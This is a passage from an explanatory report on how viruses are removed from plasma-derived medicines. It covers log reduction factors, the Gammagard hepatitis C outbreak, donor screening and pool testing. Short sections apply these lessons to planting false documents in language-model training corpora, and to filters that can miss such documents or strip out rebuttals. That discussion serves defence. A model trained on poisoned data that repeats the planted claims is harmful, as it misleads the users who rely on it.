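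Unheated concentrate remained in use after heated products were licensed, because no company had fully converted its production when it received its licence and many doctors were slow to switch. In October 1984, 19 months after the first licence, the medical advisers of the National Hemophilia Foundation told doctors to "strongly consider" heated products, but warned that protection against AIDS was still unproven.

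### Measuring how much virus a step destroys

The evidence for that advice came from spiking experiments, in which researchers add a known amount of virus to a product, treat it and measure what remains. CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS) in Persons with Hemophilia*, published the same month, describes two of them. In one, researchers added a mouse virus related to HIV to factor concentrate and heated it at 68°C for 48 hours. Infectious virus fell from 100 million particles per millilitre to two.

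Manufacturers express such results as a log reduction factor, the power of ten by which a step lowers the total amount of infectious virus:

log reduction factor = log₁₀ [(V₁ × T₁) / (V₂ × T₂)]

Here V₁ and T₁ are the material's volume and virus concentration before the step, and V₂ and T₂ are the same quantities afterwards. If the volume did not change, the mouse-virus experiment gives log₁₀(100,000,000 / 2), or about 7.7.

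In the other experiment, the CDC and Cutter added HIV itself to factor VIII at a concentration of 100,000 and detected none after 24 hours at 68°C. The experiment could not demonstrate a reduction of more than about five logs, because the researchers had added only five logs of virus. Many published reduction factors carry a "greater than" sign for the same reason.

Manufacturers now run these studies in a separate laboratory to keep live viruses such as HIV out of the factory. They build a small-scale copy of the production step with the same temperature, timing, acidity and concentrations. For viruses that do not grow well in the laboratory, they use a related or similar virus, such as a cattle virus in place of hepatitis C. In a 2009 draft guideline, the European medicines regulator, EMA, asked manufacturers to include worst-case conditions and to report how quickly the virus dies as well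 as how much of it survives. *Design Space Assessment of Virus Inactivation in Plasma‐Derived Matrices*, a 2026 study of a replacement for a detergent that the European Union has restricted on environmental grounds, tested a detergent concentration 2 per cent below the lowest level that the factory would accept, and HIV still fell below the limit of detection.

Few steps are enough on their own, so manufacturers combine them. If one step leaves a thousandth of the virus and the next leaves a thousandth of the remainder, a millionth survives. Each step has a log reduction factor of 3, and the factors add up to 6. *Blood Plasma Safety* (1998), a review by the US General Accounting Office, treats a factor below 1 as insignificant and one above 4 as clearly effective. It allows manufacturers to add factors only when each step has its own validation and works by a different mechanism. Otherwise,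 the particles that survive the first step might also be able to survive the second.

In one of GAO's examples for HIV in factor VIII, the manufacturer's purification step had a factor of 5.2 and its pasteurisation step 10.5, for a total of 15.7. If one infected donor in the pool had tested negative because of the window period, that donor's plasma might contain 10 million copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre. A paid donation is about 825 millilitres, so the pool would receive about 8 billion copies. This example counts every copy as a live virus, which considerably overstates the danger, and assumes that they all follow the factor VIII.

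Purification alone would leave about 52,000 viruses, easily enough to infect patients. A heating step with a factor of 4, which is "clearly effective" by GAO's standard, would reduce these to about five. With the full factor of 10.5, the expected number of survivors is 0.0000016, or about a 1 in 600,000 chance that the lot contains any live virus.

No one could confirm this result by testing vials, since almost all of them would be negative whether or not the process worked. The assurance comes from the validation study and from running the factory in the same way as the study. Kreil (2026), in *Virus Safety of Blood and Plasma Products*, describes how regulators now estimate the most virus a vial could contain. They multiply the highest concentration of virus that the pool test could miss by the volume of plasma needed for one vial, then divide by the total reduction. Kreil works for Takeda,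 which makes plasma products.

### Where treatment failed

A reduction factor is a ratio, so the number of surviving viruses depends on how many there were at the start. A four-log step leaves one particle out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of 10 million. Armour's licensed process heated dry concentrate for 30 hours at 60°C, less than half as long as Baxter's at the same temperature. In 1988 the CDC reported on 75 people with HIV who had used factor VIII, 18 of whom had used only one manufacturer's product, heated for 30 hours at 60°C. The manufacturer withdrew the product, and Armour changed its process to 68°C for 72 hours.

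Weak heating was more dangerous when products were made from stored plasma from untested donors. In late 1986 the CDC contacted 13 haemophilia centres in western Europe, Canada and Australia, where over 1,300 patients had still been free of HIV when heated products arrived. CDC's *Survey of Non-U.S. Hemophilia Treatment Centers for HIV Seroconversions* reports that 23 patients first tested positive after switching to these products. Most had probably caught the virus from their last unheated doses, but three children had tested negative 8, 12 and 16 months after switching and became positive later. All three had used heated concentrate made from plasma not tested for HIV. The survey found no infections from heated products made from tested plasma, although the CDC cautioned that 600 patient-years of use was too little to prove a difference.

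Non-A, non-B hepatitis was harder to stop than HIV. Armour had obtained its licence after chimpanzee studies in which its process appeared to inactivate the agent of this disease, though not hepatitis B. But Farrugia (2023) reports in *The Evolution of the Safety of Plasma Products from Pathogen Transmission* that all the early heated products except the pasteurised one continued to transmit hepatitis C to patients. Farrugia explains that raising the temperature of dry heating to 80°C solved the problem, as did solvent-detergent treatment.

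Solvent-detergent treatment does not inactivate hepatitis A virus or parvovirus B19, which causes a usually mild childhood illness, because neither has a fatty envelope to dissolve. Factor VIII treated only with solvent and detergent gave patients hepatitis A, and researchers confirmed that the product was infectious by injecting it into primates. Europe had several outbreaks. The first American cases came in late 1995, when three people fell ill after using the same lot of factor VIII, which its manufacturer then withdrew, according to CDC's *Hepatitis A Among Persons with Hemophilia Who Received Clotting Factor Concentrate* (1996).

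Solvent-detergent treatment has a reduction factor of about zero for hepatitis A, however high its factor for HIV, so a longer treatment would not have helped. Manufacturers needed a second step that worked differently. Tuna and Simon's review describes which viruses the main methods work against.

| Method | Viruses with an envelope | Hepatitis A | Parvovirus B19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent-detergent | Effective | Not dependable | Not dependable |
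| Pasteurisation | Effective | Effective | Partly effective |
| Dry heat | Effective | Not listed | Effective |
| Nanofiltration (straining out viruses by size) | Effective | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter |

European regulators came to require two complementary inactivation or removal steps, and Kreil credits this rule with ending virus transmission by plasma products. Albumin needs only one dedicated step because fractionation already removes much of the virus. In an experiment that Farrugia cites, researchers added 7.5 logs of hepatitis B per millilitre to a plasma pool. Fractionation removed five to six logs, and pasteurisation inactivated the rest. Unpasteurised albumin did transmit hepatitis.

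Two steps can still be too few for a virus that is both common and hard to inactivate. About half the population has had parvovirus B19, and some donors carry enormous amounts of it. EMA's *Note for Guidance on the warning on transmissible agents* notes that a step may remove several logs of B19 and still be overwhelmed by a heavily contaminated pool. Manufacturers therefore also test for B19 and reject any pool with more than 10,000 international units per millilitre. The test only has to keep the total within the amount that the process can destroy, so it can miss some infected donations. Hepatitis E virus is also hard to inactivate. *Thermal Inactivation of Hepatitis E Virus*, a 2025 review, reports that heating at 60°C alone was insufficient in some factor VIII products, while dry heat at 80°C was effective.

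### How much of the safety came from treatment

GAO's 1998 figures make it possible to separate the effect of treatment from that of screening. Among paid donors, about one donation in 1,765 had passed every test but was potentially infectious because the donor was in the window period for HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C. Centres had begun to store plasma for 60 days and discard it if the donor later tested positive, which lowered the rate to one in 10,959.

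GAO's summary starts from a different figure, one in 3,834, which makes the improvement look smaller. That figure counts donations that tested positive, which centres threw away in any case. It also appears to be wrong by a factor of ten. The rates that GAO lists add up to 261 positive donations per 100,000, or one in 383, but GAO divided a million, instead of 100,000, by 261.

At a rate of one infectious donation in 10,959, a pool of 60,000 paid donations would contain about 5.5 infectious donations. On average, about three would carry hepatitis B and two hepatitis C, while roughly one pool in eleven would contain HIV. The formula for contaminated pools gives a 99.6 per cent chance that such a pool contained at least one of the three viruses. Volunteers' plasma was only slightly better. A pool of the same size would contain 3.8 infectious donations and have a 98 per cent chance of contamination.

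GAO found no documented case of HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C transmission from a properly inactivated plasma product since 1988. Tuna and Simon date the last known transmissions later, to 1990 for haemophilia patients and 1994 overall, probably because they also count products that had not been properly treated. Either way, manufacturers were turning pools that almost always contained a dangerous virus into medicines that did not transmit it.

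The absence of reported cases slightly overstates how well the treatment works. Patients vaccinated against hepatitis B would not have caught it even from a contaminated vial, and many older patients already had all three viruses, so a new exposure would not have shown. Exposure also does not always cause infection. In one hepatitis C outbreak that GAO cites, no more than 30 per cent of even the most heavily exposed patients caught the virus. But that outbreak came from Gammagard, an immune globulin that had not been through an inactivation step, while treated products made from plasma that had passed the same kind of donor screening were not spreading hepatitis C. GAO noted that two immune globulins for injection into muscle were still made without inactivation in 1998.

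Blood banks screen and test their donors but cannot treat red cells with heat or solvent-detergent, as manufacturers do with plasma products. After West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, the FDA required blood banks, but not plasma manufacturers, to look for it with nucleic acid testing (NAT), which detects a virus's genetic material. Kreil reports that transfusions transmitted the virus even after testing began, and that plasma products never did. The manufacturers had no special defence against West Nile virus, but their processes already destroyed viruses with envelopes, which include West Nile.

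These treatments depend on factories carrying them out correctly. When FDA inspectors visited the four main American manufacturers in 1996 and 1997, they recorded between 87 and 139 problems at each. In several lots of factor VIII, the inactivation process had departed from its specification, and staff had either not noticed or not corrected it. Two of the companies ended up under court-supervised agreements. No one is known to have caught HIV or hepatitis B or C as a result, which suggests that the processes had some margin for error. EMA's draft guideline also advises keeping treated material away from untreated material, because a small amount of untreated material can undo the treatment.

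### Making factor VIII without plasma

Manufacturers can also make clotting factors without pooled plasma. They put the human gene for factor VIII into hamster cells, grow the cells in tanks and extract the protein from the liquid. This recombinant factor VIII reached the American market in the early 1990s, and the FDA had approved a recombinant factor IX by 1998. Neither product had transmitted a human virus by then.

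Recombinant products did not completely end the reliance on donated plasma. GAO noted that their makers might still use human-derived materials in production or add them to the final vial. A developer who replaced web pages with model-written text would face a similar problem, because the model would have learned from the web.

### Whether a corpus can be treated

Training data has no equivalent of the fatty envelope. Planted and legitimate documents contain the same kinds of words, and no known process can disable the planted ones across a whole corpus without harming the rest. Deduplication comes closest, since it acts on every document without anyone having to decide which are bad, but it removes only surplus copies.

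Validation would transfer more easily. A developer could add known test documents to a copy of the raw crawl, run the normal cleaning steps and count how many came through. Graf and colleagues' simulation of text planted in comment sections was similar. The results could be expressed as log reduction factors, so a filter that catches 99 per cent of bad documents would have a factor of 2. To be almost certainly clean, the billion-document corpus described earlier would need a factor of 5, which is above GAO's threshold for a clearly effective step against viruses.

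Developers could add the factors of two filters only if the filters missed different documents. Two classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same ones, so running both could achieve little more than running one. A measured factor could also soon be outdated, because people who plant documents can adapt once they know how a filter works.

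## The Gammagard hepatitis C outbreak of 1993 and 1994

By the late 1980s, every American clotting factor concentrate went through a virus inactivation step, but some immune globulins did not. Immune globulins are concentrated antibodies that doctors give to patients such as those whose immune systems make too few of their own. These products had rarely infected anyone, so inactivating viruses in them seemed less urgent.

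Early immunoglobulin products were injected into muscle. *Manufacture of Immunoglobulin Products for Patients with Primary Antibody Deficiencies* (Farrugia and Quinti, 2014) reports that 15 to 25 per cent of patients had severe reactions when doctors injected them into a vein instead. By the end of the 1970s manufacturers had intravenous versions that patients tolerated well, and doctors could give much larger doses. But immunoglobulin's good safety record came mostly from the intramuscular products. *The epidemiology of virus transmission by plasma derivatives* (Tabor, 1999) describes a small study of two products made from the same donors' plasma. All 12 people who received an experimental intravenous product caught non-A, non-B hepatitis, and none of the 12 who received the intramuscular product did.

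Baxter's intravenous product, Gammagard, went on sale in the United States in 1986 and had a good record for seven years. It began to infect patients after Baxter switched to plasma that had passed a better hepatitis C test.

### The outbreak

On 21 February 1994 the FDA learned of 14 possible cases of hepatitis C among Gammagard patients in three countries. Baxter withdrew the product worldwide two days later. The American Red Cross also withdrew Polygam, which Baxter made for it from Red Cross plasma.

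By 19 July the CDC had received 112 reports from the United States, 111 about Gammagard users and one about a Polygam user. CDC's *Outbreak of Hepatitis C Associated with Intravenous Immunoglobulin Administration* (1994) reports that these illnesses began between October 1993 and June 1994. Investigators had information on other risk factors, such as transfusions or injecting drugs, for 74 of the patients, and 68 of those patients had no other risk factors.

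Case reports can't give a rate of infection, so the CDC also studied patients at one hospital. It found hepatitis C in 16 of 245 people who had received Gammagard and in none of 55 who had received only other brands. If the brand had made no difference, all 16 cases would have been among the Gammagard users about 4 per cent of the time. *Hepatitis C Virus Infection Associated with Administration of Intravenous Immune Globulin* (Bresee and colleagues, 1996) gives the final count as 23 of 210 against none of 52, which would happen by chance about 0.5 per cent of the time. At least nine lots must have been infectious to account for all the cases.

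Some infected patients had not caught the virus from Gammagard. The National Institutes of Health tested 132 recipients at its research hospital and found 13 with hepatitis C (NIH, 1996). Stored blood samples showed that 11 of them had the virus before they received the suspect product. Antibody tests could also miss infections, since many of the patients were ill because they made few antibodies.

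The CDC expected more than 60 per cent of infected people to develop chronic hepatitis. *Recurrent and Sustained Viral Infections in Primary Immunodeficiencies*, a later review, reports that hepatitis C was sometimes rapidly fatal in people with antibody deficiencies.

### More virus in lots from better-screened plasma

Manufacturers could screen donors for hepatitis C from 1990. The first-generation test detected antibodies to a single piece of the virus. A second-generation test soon replaced it and identified more infected donors because it detected antibodies to several pieces.

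An FDA laboratory then tested Gammagard lots for the virus's genetic material, RNA, using the polymerase chain reaction, a form of NAT that copies a genetic sequence until there is enough to detect. The laboratory's report for 1996, available in the grants database Grantome, gives results for two versions of the method. The newer version was about four times as sensitive.

| Screening of the plasma | Lots tested | Positive, older method | Positive, newer method |
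|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| First-generation test, for some or all of it | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-generation test, for over 99 per cent | 43 | 25 | 32 |

The positive lot from unscreened plasma also contained less RNA, at 2 units per gram of antibody, compared with between 10 and 7,000 in the positive lots from the best-screened plasma. In an earlier round of tests, also listed on Grantome, 15 of 26 lots made in 1993 were positive. Baxter had made all 15 since April, when it switched entirely to plasma screened with the second-generation test.

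These tests were not very reliable for individual lots. Two laboratories tested the same 24 lots from well-screened plasma. According to Grantome, one found 16 positive, the other found 14, and 20 were positive in at least one laboratory, so the two agreed on only ten positive lots. Such errors still could not explain the difference between well-screened and unscreened plasma, which was far too large.

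### How screening could have removed a protection

People with an established hepatitis C infection usually carry both the virus and antibodies to it. Before screening, their plasma added a lot of both to the pool, where the antibodies could bind to virus from any donor. FDA scientists proposed that this binding had protected patients by making the virus less infectious and easier to separate from the immune globulin during fractionation.

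The antibody test excluded donors who had antibody to hepatitis C, but not infected donors still in the window period, before antibody becomes detectable. Virus from those donors now entered a pool with almost no antibody to neutralise it. This explanation fits the order of events, since the outbreak followed the introduction of the second-generation test, which removed more antibody from the pool than the first.

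Hepatitis B screening had not caused this problem because it tested for a viral protein, which excluded donors who carried the virus but kept those who had recovered and had only antibodies. Tabor reports that almost all intramuscular lots had low levels of hepatitis B antibody in 1967, whereas every lot had higher levels from 1979. A hepatitis C test that looked for antibodies instead excluded people who had recovered and admitted people who had just caught the virus.

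Laboratory work supports both parts of the proposal. In an experiment that Tabor cites, fractionation reduced hepatitis C RNA by 4.7 logs when the plasma contained antibodies and by 3.5 logs when it did not, so the share of the virus left in the product was about 16 times as large without antibodies. The FDA laboratory found that the virus in the Gammagard lot with the most RNA had a density of 1.08 grams per millilitre, compared with 1.16 in an intramuscular product made from unscreened plasma. Antibodies make the particles denser, so the lower density suggests that the virus in Gammagard was not bound to antibodies.

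### The warning of 1990

In a 1990 letter to *The Lancet*, "Anti-HCV screening and plasma fractionation: the case against", John Finlayson and D. L. Tankersley had warned that removing antibodies from the pools might make plasma products less safe.

In November 1990 the FDA recommended the new test for blood that would go directly to patients. But it did not recommend withholding antibody-positive plasma from manufacturers, because no one knew how this would affect products such as immune globulin.

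*The Effect on the Safety of Intravenous Immunoglobulin of Testing Plasma* (Biswas et al., 1994) describes an experiment on hepatitis C transmission in five chimpanzees. The researchers pooled plasma from 2,887 donors who had tested negative. They gave two animals the unprocessed plasma, and both caught hepatitis C. Seven manufacturers made immune globulin from the same plasma, and the other three animals received equal doses of each company's product. None of the three was infected 15 months later. The researchers then gave two of them plasma known to be infectious, and both became infected, so they had not been immune.

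Finlayson and the other experimenters concluded that excluding antibody-positive plasma did not make immune globulin less safe. The FDA later required the antibody test for source plasma. The paper appeared in February 1994, the month Baxter withdrew Gammagard.

Three animals were too few to justify much confidence. If each had faced the 11 per cent risk that Bresee and colleagues later found among Gammagard patients, there was about a 70 per cent chance that all three would escape infection. The experiment also used the first-generation test, but manufacturers had moved to the second-generation test by the time of the outbreak. Farrugia and Quinti regard this as the crucial difference, because the older test let through some donors with antibodies to the virus's outer envelope, the antibodies most likely to neutralise it.

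### How strong the explanation is

Farrugia and Quinti call the antibody explanation persuasive, and it is probably broadly right. But it rests mainly on comparing lots made at different times, so another change at Baxter could have contributed.

The FDA laboratory's own measurements of antibodies to the envelope proteins raise a difficulty. It found much higher levels in Gammagard from unscreened plasma than from screened plasma, but no significant difference between plasma screened with the first-generation test and plasma screened with the second. One of the pools with very low levels came from 2,887 donors and was apparently the pool from the chimpanzee experiment. If so, a pool already low in envelope antibodies still yielded harmless immune globulin. Other antibodies may have mattered more, or the three animals may have escaped infection by chance.

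The fractionation experiment doesn't fully explain the results either. A product that kept 16 times as large a share of the virus would contain more of it than before only if screening left more than a sixteenth of the virus in the pool. Tabor cites a study that found hepatitis C RNA in 90 per cent of unscreened pools and in none of the pools screened with the second-generation test. Screening had evidently removed most of the virus, so poorer separation may explain only part of the RNA found in the 1993 lots.

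Other manufacturers' products did not infect anyone, although antibody screening was widespread by then. The CDC also tested 513 people who had received intramuscular immune globulin in 1993 and found no new infections. Tabor attributes this to other manufacturing processes removing more virus, which gave them a greater margin of safety. Losing the antibodies was probably dangerous only in a process that had relied on them.

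### The amount of virus

The hospital study also found that risk rose with dose. None of the patients who had received only RNA-negative lots caught hepatitis C. Among the quarter of patients who had received the most viral RNA, 29 per cent did. GAO adds that the risk rose with the number of positive lots a patient had received. It says most of these patients still avoided infection because the doses varied and ordinary manufacturing steps had made the virus less infectious.

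The limit of about 30 per cent applies only to that group of patients. One Gammagard batch used in Britain infected at least 28 of 34 recipients with almost identical viruses, which points to a single source.

An older Irish outbreak gives similar evidence. In the 1970s Ireland's blood service began making anti-D, an antibody product given to women to protect later pregnancies, by a new method so that it could supply the whole country from local plasma. The method removed little virus, and plasma from one infected donor infected about 400 women. In *Transmission rates of hepatitis C virus by different batches*, Lawlor, Power and colleagues later compared the viral RNA in the batches with the health of 1,342 recipients. Batches with more than 10,000 copies per millilitre infected up to 60 per cent of their recipients, while batches with no detectable RNA very rarely infected anyone.

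A test for RNA could therefore identify the most dangerous lots, but a negative result did not guarantee that a lot was harmless.

### Treatment and lot testing

Baxter began producing Gammagard with an added solvent-detergent treatment in mid-May 1994. Farrugia and Quinti say that the step had been under development for some years and that the FDA approved it hastily after the outbreak. Earlier use of the treatment would probably have prevented the infections, regardless of any change in the antibodies. By 1995 every manufacturer of intravenous immune globulin had a virus-inactivation step.

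Many intramuscular products were still not treated to inactivate viruses. From 27 December 1994 the FDA tested every lot of untreated immune globulin for hepatitis C RNA before release. At first about 90 per cent of lots had no detectable RNA, and the FDA released them. From March 1995 it also tested unexpired lots already on sale. The manufacturer Miles withdrew lots from five intramuscular products that it had released before testing began. Pink Sheet's *In Brief*, a trade-press notice, quotes the company as calling this a "precautionary measure".

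Few later lots failed. By the time of the 1996 report, the FDA laboratory had tested about 130 intramuscular lots from seven manufacturers. It had given every manufacturer its protocol and a reference sample containing a little hepatitis C RNA, so the companies tested their own lots first and submitted those that passed. This was a success for the policy, but it meant the official failure rate no longer measured how often contamination occurred.

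The sensitivity of the method continued to matter. One patient who received 2 millilitres of intramuscular immune globulin to prevent hepatitis A was found to have hepatitis C about two years later. The lot contained so little RNA that only the newer method detected it. The viruses in the lot and the patient were both type 1a, but so were most of those in the Gammagard outbreak, and no one had kept a sample of the patient's blood from before the injection. The FDA and the CDC then checked about 200 other recipients of the lot. Grantome reports that 3.1 per cent had hepatitis C antibodies, but that genetic analysis did not establish that the lot had infected them. The FDA had adopted the newer method for all lot testing in March 1996 because it was better at detecting the reference sample.

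European regulators drew a different lesson from the outbreak. Their expert working party emphasized validated inactivation and saw antibody screening as a way to reduce the amount of virus entering the process, according to Britain's medicines regulator, the MCA (1996). Later experience supports their view. Manufacturers continued to exclude antibody-positive plasma, yet Tabor reports no hepatitis C from intravenous immune globulin after 1994. The FDA accepted a similar principle when it exempted intramuscular products from RNA testing once their makers had validated an inactivation step.

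### Side effects of filtering a corpus

None of these sources discusses training data, but a corpus filter could remove a protection in a similar way. If a developer drops every page that mentions a false medical claim, most of the dropped pages might be rebuttals. A planted page that makes the claim in unusual words could pass the filter, like a donor in the window period, and the model would then be trained on the claim with little to contradict it. Experiments would be needed to show whether this makes the model more likely to repeat the claim.

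The Gammagard outbreak also suggests repeating that experiment whenever the screening changes. Scientists had identified the protection and tested what would happen without it, but manufacturers then changed the screening test. Tabor concludes that immune globulins are safe only if someone reassesses them after every change in donor selection or manufacture. For a training corpus, developers would train small models on the data from before and after each filter change, then test the models for the harm the filter is meant to prevent. Olmo 3's developers trained small models in much the same way to choose their data mixture. Counting the bad documents removed would not reveal this kind of failure, since the second-generation test did exclude more infected donors.

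## How a plasma lot is released today

A plasma lot now goes through many checks besides the RNA test that the FDA introduced after the Gammagard outbreak, and most of them happen before the plasma is pooled.

### From the donor to a frozen unit

Staff at American collection centres confirm a paid donor's identity at every visit, using a photograph on file or a method at least as reliable. This rule and most others for American centres appear in *Source Plasma*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

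The donor then answers a questionnaire about health, travel and risks such as injecting drugs, needle injuries and recent transfusions. Tuna and Simon explain that donors complete the full version at their first two visits and once a year after that, and a shorter version at the visits in between. Several countries now ask every donor about risky sexual practices, regardless of sexual orientation.

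Staff label each unit of plasma with a number that leads back to the donor, and the donor's record lists the unit. They freeze the plasma at −20°C or colder. If the plasma is for injectable products, the centre is not allowed to mix it with anyone else's, so each donation stays separate and can be removed until the manufacturer pools it.

A laboratory tests every donation for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C. Blood banks must also test for other infections, including West Nile virus and Chagas disease, but eCFR's *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections* exempts source plasma from these tests. In the Federal Register's *Requirements for blood and blood components intended for transfusion* (2015), the FDA justified the exemption by citing later steps that inactivate or remove pathogens.

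The same rules let manufacturers use plasma containing antibodies to the hepatitis B core, provided that the other tests are negative. Donald Francis of the CDC wanted to use this antibody as a surrogate test for AIDS in 1983. There is now a specific test for HIV, and accepting these donors probably also keeps some protective hepatitis B antibodies in the pool. The FDA still requires centres to test donors for syphilis, another surrogate test, even though plasma products can't transmit it because the plasma is frozen. Tuna and Simon say this is mainly a public health measure, though a positive result may also point to sexual behaviour that carries other risks.

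Any donor who tests positive for HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C goes on the National Donor Deferral Registry. All American source plasma centres use it, so a rejected donor can't go and donate at a competitor. The FDA allows centres to readmit donors if further tests do not confirm the positive result, but some companies never do because the procedure is too complicated.

Before a new donor's plasma can go into an injectable product, the centre must have found the donor eligible, with negative tests, on two occasions in the past six months. The second round of tests can detect an infection that was in its window period at the first visit. The rule also excludes plasma from people who donate once and never return, who are a riskier group. EMA's *Guideline on epidemiological data on blood transmissible infections* (2026) lets manufacturers assume that new infections are three times as common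 among people tested for the first time as among repeat donors.

Laboratories also use NAT to look for viral genetic material, combining small samples from 96 donations into a mini-pool and testing the mixture. If it is positive, they retest the donations in it to find the infected unit and discard it. Blood banks use smaller mini-pools, which dilute each sample less, because red cells do not undergo viral inactivation afterwards. NAT has shortened the window period to about 9 days for HIV, 7 for hepatitis C and 38 for hepatitis B.

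### The inventory hold

The manufacturer then keeps the frozen unit in an inventory hold so that staff can remove it if the donor later tests positive or reveals a risk that should have excluded them.

The hold began as a voluntary industry measure, and GAO's 1998 figures suggest that it removed more than four-fifths of the infectious donations that had passed every test. The FDA made it compulsory only in 2016, requiring at least 60 days for plasma from paid donors. In April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic threatened supplies, the agency allowed centres to release plasma after 45 days. FDA's *Compliance Policy Regarding Blood and Blood Component Donation Suitability, Donor Eligibility* (2023) kept the 45-day option after the emergency. The regulation still required 60 days in August 2026, but the FDA does not intend to act against a company that waits only 45.

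The shorter hold matters most for hepatitis B. Suppose a regular donor catches it just before giving plasma, and NAT can't detect the virus for 38 days. A 60-day hold leaves 22 days in which a positive test would keep that unit out of a pool, while a 45-day hold leaves only seven. Someone who gives plasma twice a week, the current American maximum, would probably return in time, but someone who gives it once a month might not. For HIV and hepatitis C, even the shorter hold leaves about five weeks.

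The FDA justified the change by citing the available safety data and the need for more plasma. That seems reasonable now that NAT finds most infections much sooner than antibody tests did. But the length of the hold makes no difference if an established donor becomes infected, gives plasma once more and never comes back.

### Tracing earlier donations

When a donor tests positive for HIV, the centre must also identify the donor's earlier donations within three days, generally as far back as 12 months before the last negative test. It must quarantine any in-date donations it still holds and tell the companies that received the others to do the same.

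One large exception is that companies need not quarantine plasma already in a pool if they will use it only in products with a validated process for removing or inactivating viruses. The exception avoids much of the shortage that manufacturers feared in 1983, when the FDA's advisers debated automatic withdrawals and most products had no such treatment.

European law requires countries to make blood and blood components traceable from donor to recipient and back. The European Commission's *Manufacture of medicinal products derived from human blood or plasma* (2011) has separate chapters on tracing and on keeping samples of plasma pools. Laboratories can use a stored sample to re-examine a pool if a new question arises after the plasma has gone into medicines.

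### The plasma master file

The European Union also requires manufacturers to describe their whole plasma supply. Most of this information goes into a plasma master file, which covers everything from collection to the pool. Certification of the file is optional, but a manufacturer without a certified file must put the same information in its application for each medicine. The European Commission's *Eudralex Volume 3 Annexes to Guideline on the Scientific Data Requirements* provides forms for listing the products made from the plasma, the sites that collect, test and store it, and the organisations that transport it.

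Under EMA's *Plasma Master File (PMF) requirements* (2026), a collection centre needs a signed contract to supply the manufacturer and a satisfactory inspection by a European authority before it can be added to the file. The manufacturer or an independent auditor must normally visit the site as well, even if another company has already audited it. A closed centre stays in the file while the manufacturer has any of its plasma in stock. EMA wants centres that supply no plasma to be removed, because listing them makes it harder to link the medicines to their real sources.

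Manufacturers update the file every year. For each centre, they report how many donors tested positive for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C in that year and the four before it. They count people tested for the first time separately from repeat donors. The first-time results show how common infection is among people who come to donate. Positive results in repeat donors are mostly new infections, which matter more for the pool because a newly infected donor may already have given plasma during the window period.

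EMA's guideline converts the rate of new infections into a risk per donation:

window-period risk = new infections per donor per year × length of the window period in years

The guideline recommends worst-case windows of 15 days for HIV, 8 for hepatitis C and 35 for hepatitis B. If five repeat donors in 100,000 became infected with HIV each year, the risk that a donation came from the window period would be 0.00005 × 15/365, or about two per million. A pool of 5,000 such donations would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, before allowing for the inventory hold.

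The guideline, whose latest revision took effect in July 2026, also sets out how manufacturers should find centres with unusually high infection rates. They rank comparable centres by their rates over five years and set an alert limit at the 95th percentile. The limits differ by virus, region, type of plasma and type of donor. Manufacturers must list and evaluate any centre above the limit that has at least three positive donors, since one or two could easily be due to chance.

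Because the limit is a percentile, about one centre in 20 will exceed it even if every centre is doing well, so exceeding it doesn't automatically disqualify a centre. A more serious weakness is that a newly calculated limit would rise if infection rates rose everywhere. EMA partly guards against this by asking manufacturers to chart the trends, justify any increase in a limit, and recalculate limits only every five years.

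EMA requires a manufacturer to deal with poor donor selection at a high-rate centre, even if virus inactivation can destroy far more virus than the centre's donors could introduce. This is stricter than the American approach to tracing, where inactivation excuses a company from quarantining pooled plasma.

EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the Guideline on the Scientific Data* (2025) says the main guideline on master files, which dates from 2007, needs updating to match a new EU regulation on blood, tissues and other human material that applies from August 2027. Other countries use similar files. Saudi Arabia's regulator, SFDA (2023), also asks manufacturers to report the number of pools and mini-pools that tested positive, and any donations they later realised they should have excluded.

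### What a pool test can detect

Once the hold ends, the manufacturer thaws and pools the plasma. Before processing it further, the manufacturer tests the pool for hepatitis B surface antigen and HIV antibodies, and uses NAT to look for HIV, hepatitis A, B and C, and parvovirus B19. HIV and the hepatitis viruses must be undetectable by NAT, while B19 only has to be below 10,000 international units per millilitre.

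The difficulty is that pooling dilutes each donation. A donation of about 0.8 litres makes up one part in 2,500 of a 2,000-litre pool and one part in 5,000 of a 4,000-litre pool, and its virus concentration falls by the same factor. The table shows the resulting concentration for a single infected donation, in copies of viral genetic material per millilitre.

| In the donation | In a mini-pool of 96 | In a 2,000-litre pool | In a 4,000-litre pool |
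|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 104,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 400 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 1,040 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Europe requires nucleic acid testing (NAT) of plasma pools for hepatitis C, as the EMA notes. Suppose, for illustration, that a test reliably detects 100 copies per millilitre. It would detect the first two donations in either pool and the third only in the mini-pool, but would miss the fourth in both. A donor with 1,000 copies per millilitre could be in the first days of an infection, before the virus has multiplied.

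With equally sensitive tests, the mini-pool test is therefore 26 to 52 times better than the manufacturing pool test at finding one infected donation. A single donation that correctly passes the mini-pool test can't cause a positive result in the manufacturing pool. It would take at least 26 weakly infected donations, each just below the mini-pool test's limit. A positive manufacturing pool is more likely to result from a laboratory error, a faulty test or a unit that staff should have discarded.

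A pool that tests negative can still contain a lot of virus. At just under 100 copies per millilitre, a 4,000-litre pool would hold nearly 400 million copies. But even if every copy were a live virus, the total log reduction factor of 15.7 in GAO's factor VIII example would leave about a 1 in 12 million chance that any survived.

One donation would need to contain 25 million to 50 million units of B19 per millilitre to push an otherwise clean pool over the limit. Laboratories can therefore accept weakly positive mini-pools and look for the few donors with extremely high levels.

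### Why testing the finished product is not enough

The manufacturer then separates the proteins, applies its inactivation steps and fills the vials. It also tests the finished lot, but these tests can't establish that the lot is free of viruses. Tuna and Simon write that "testing the final container is not suitable to demonstrate safety". Tuna works for the Plasma Protein Therapeutics Association, the manufacturers' trade body, and Simon is a physician under contract to it.

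This conclusion is correct, although the association's members have an interest in it because they would pay for any extra testing. If one vial in 1,000 contained a virus, testing 20 vials would find a contaminated one only about 2 per cent of the time. A laboratory would need to test about 3,000 vials for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and every test uses up product that a patient could have received. Testing a few vials works much better for properties that all the vials share, such as the strength of the clotting factor.

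### Official release in the United States

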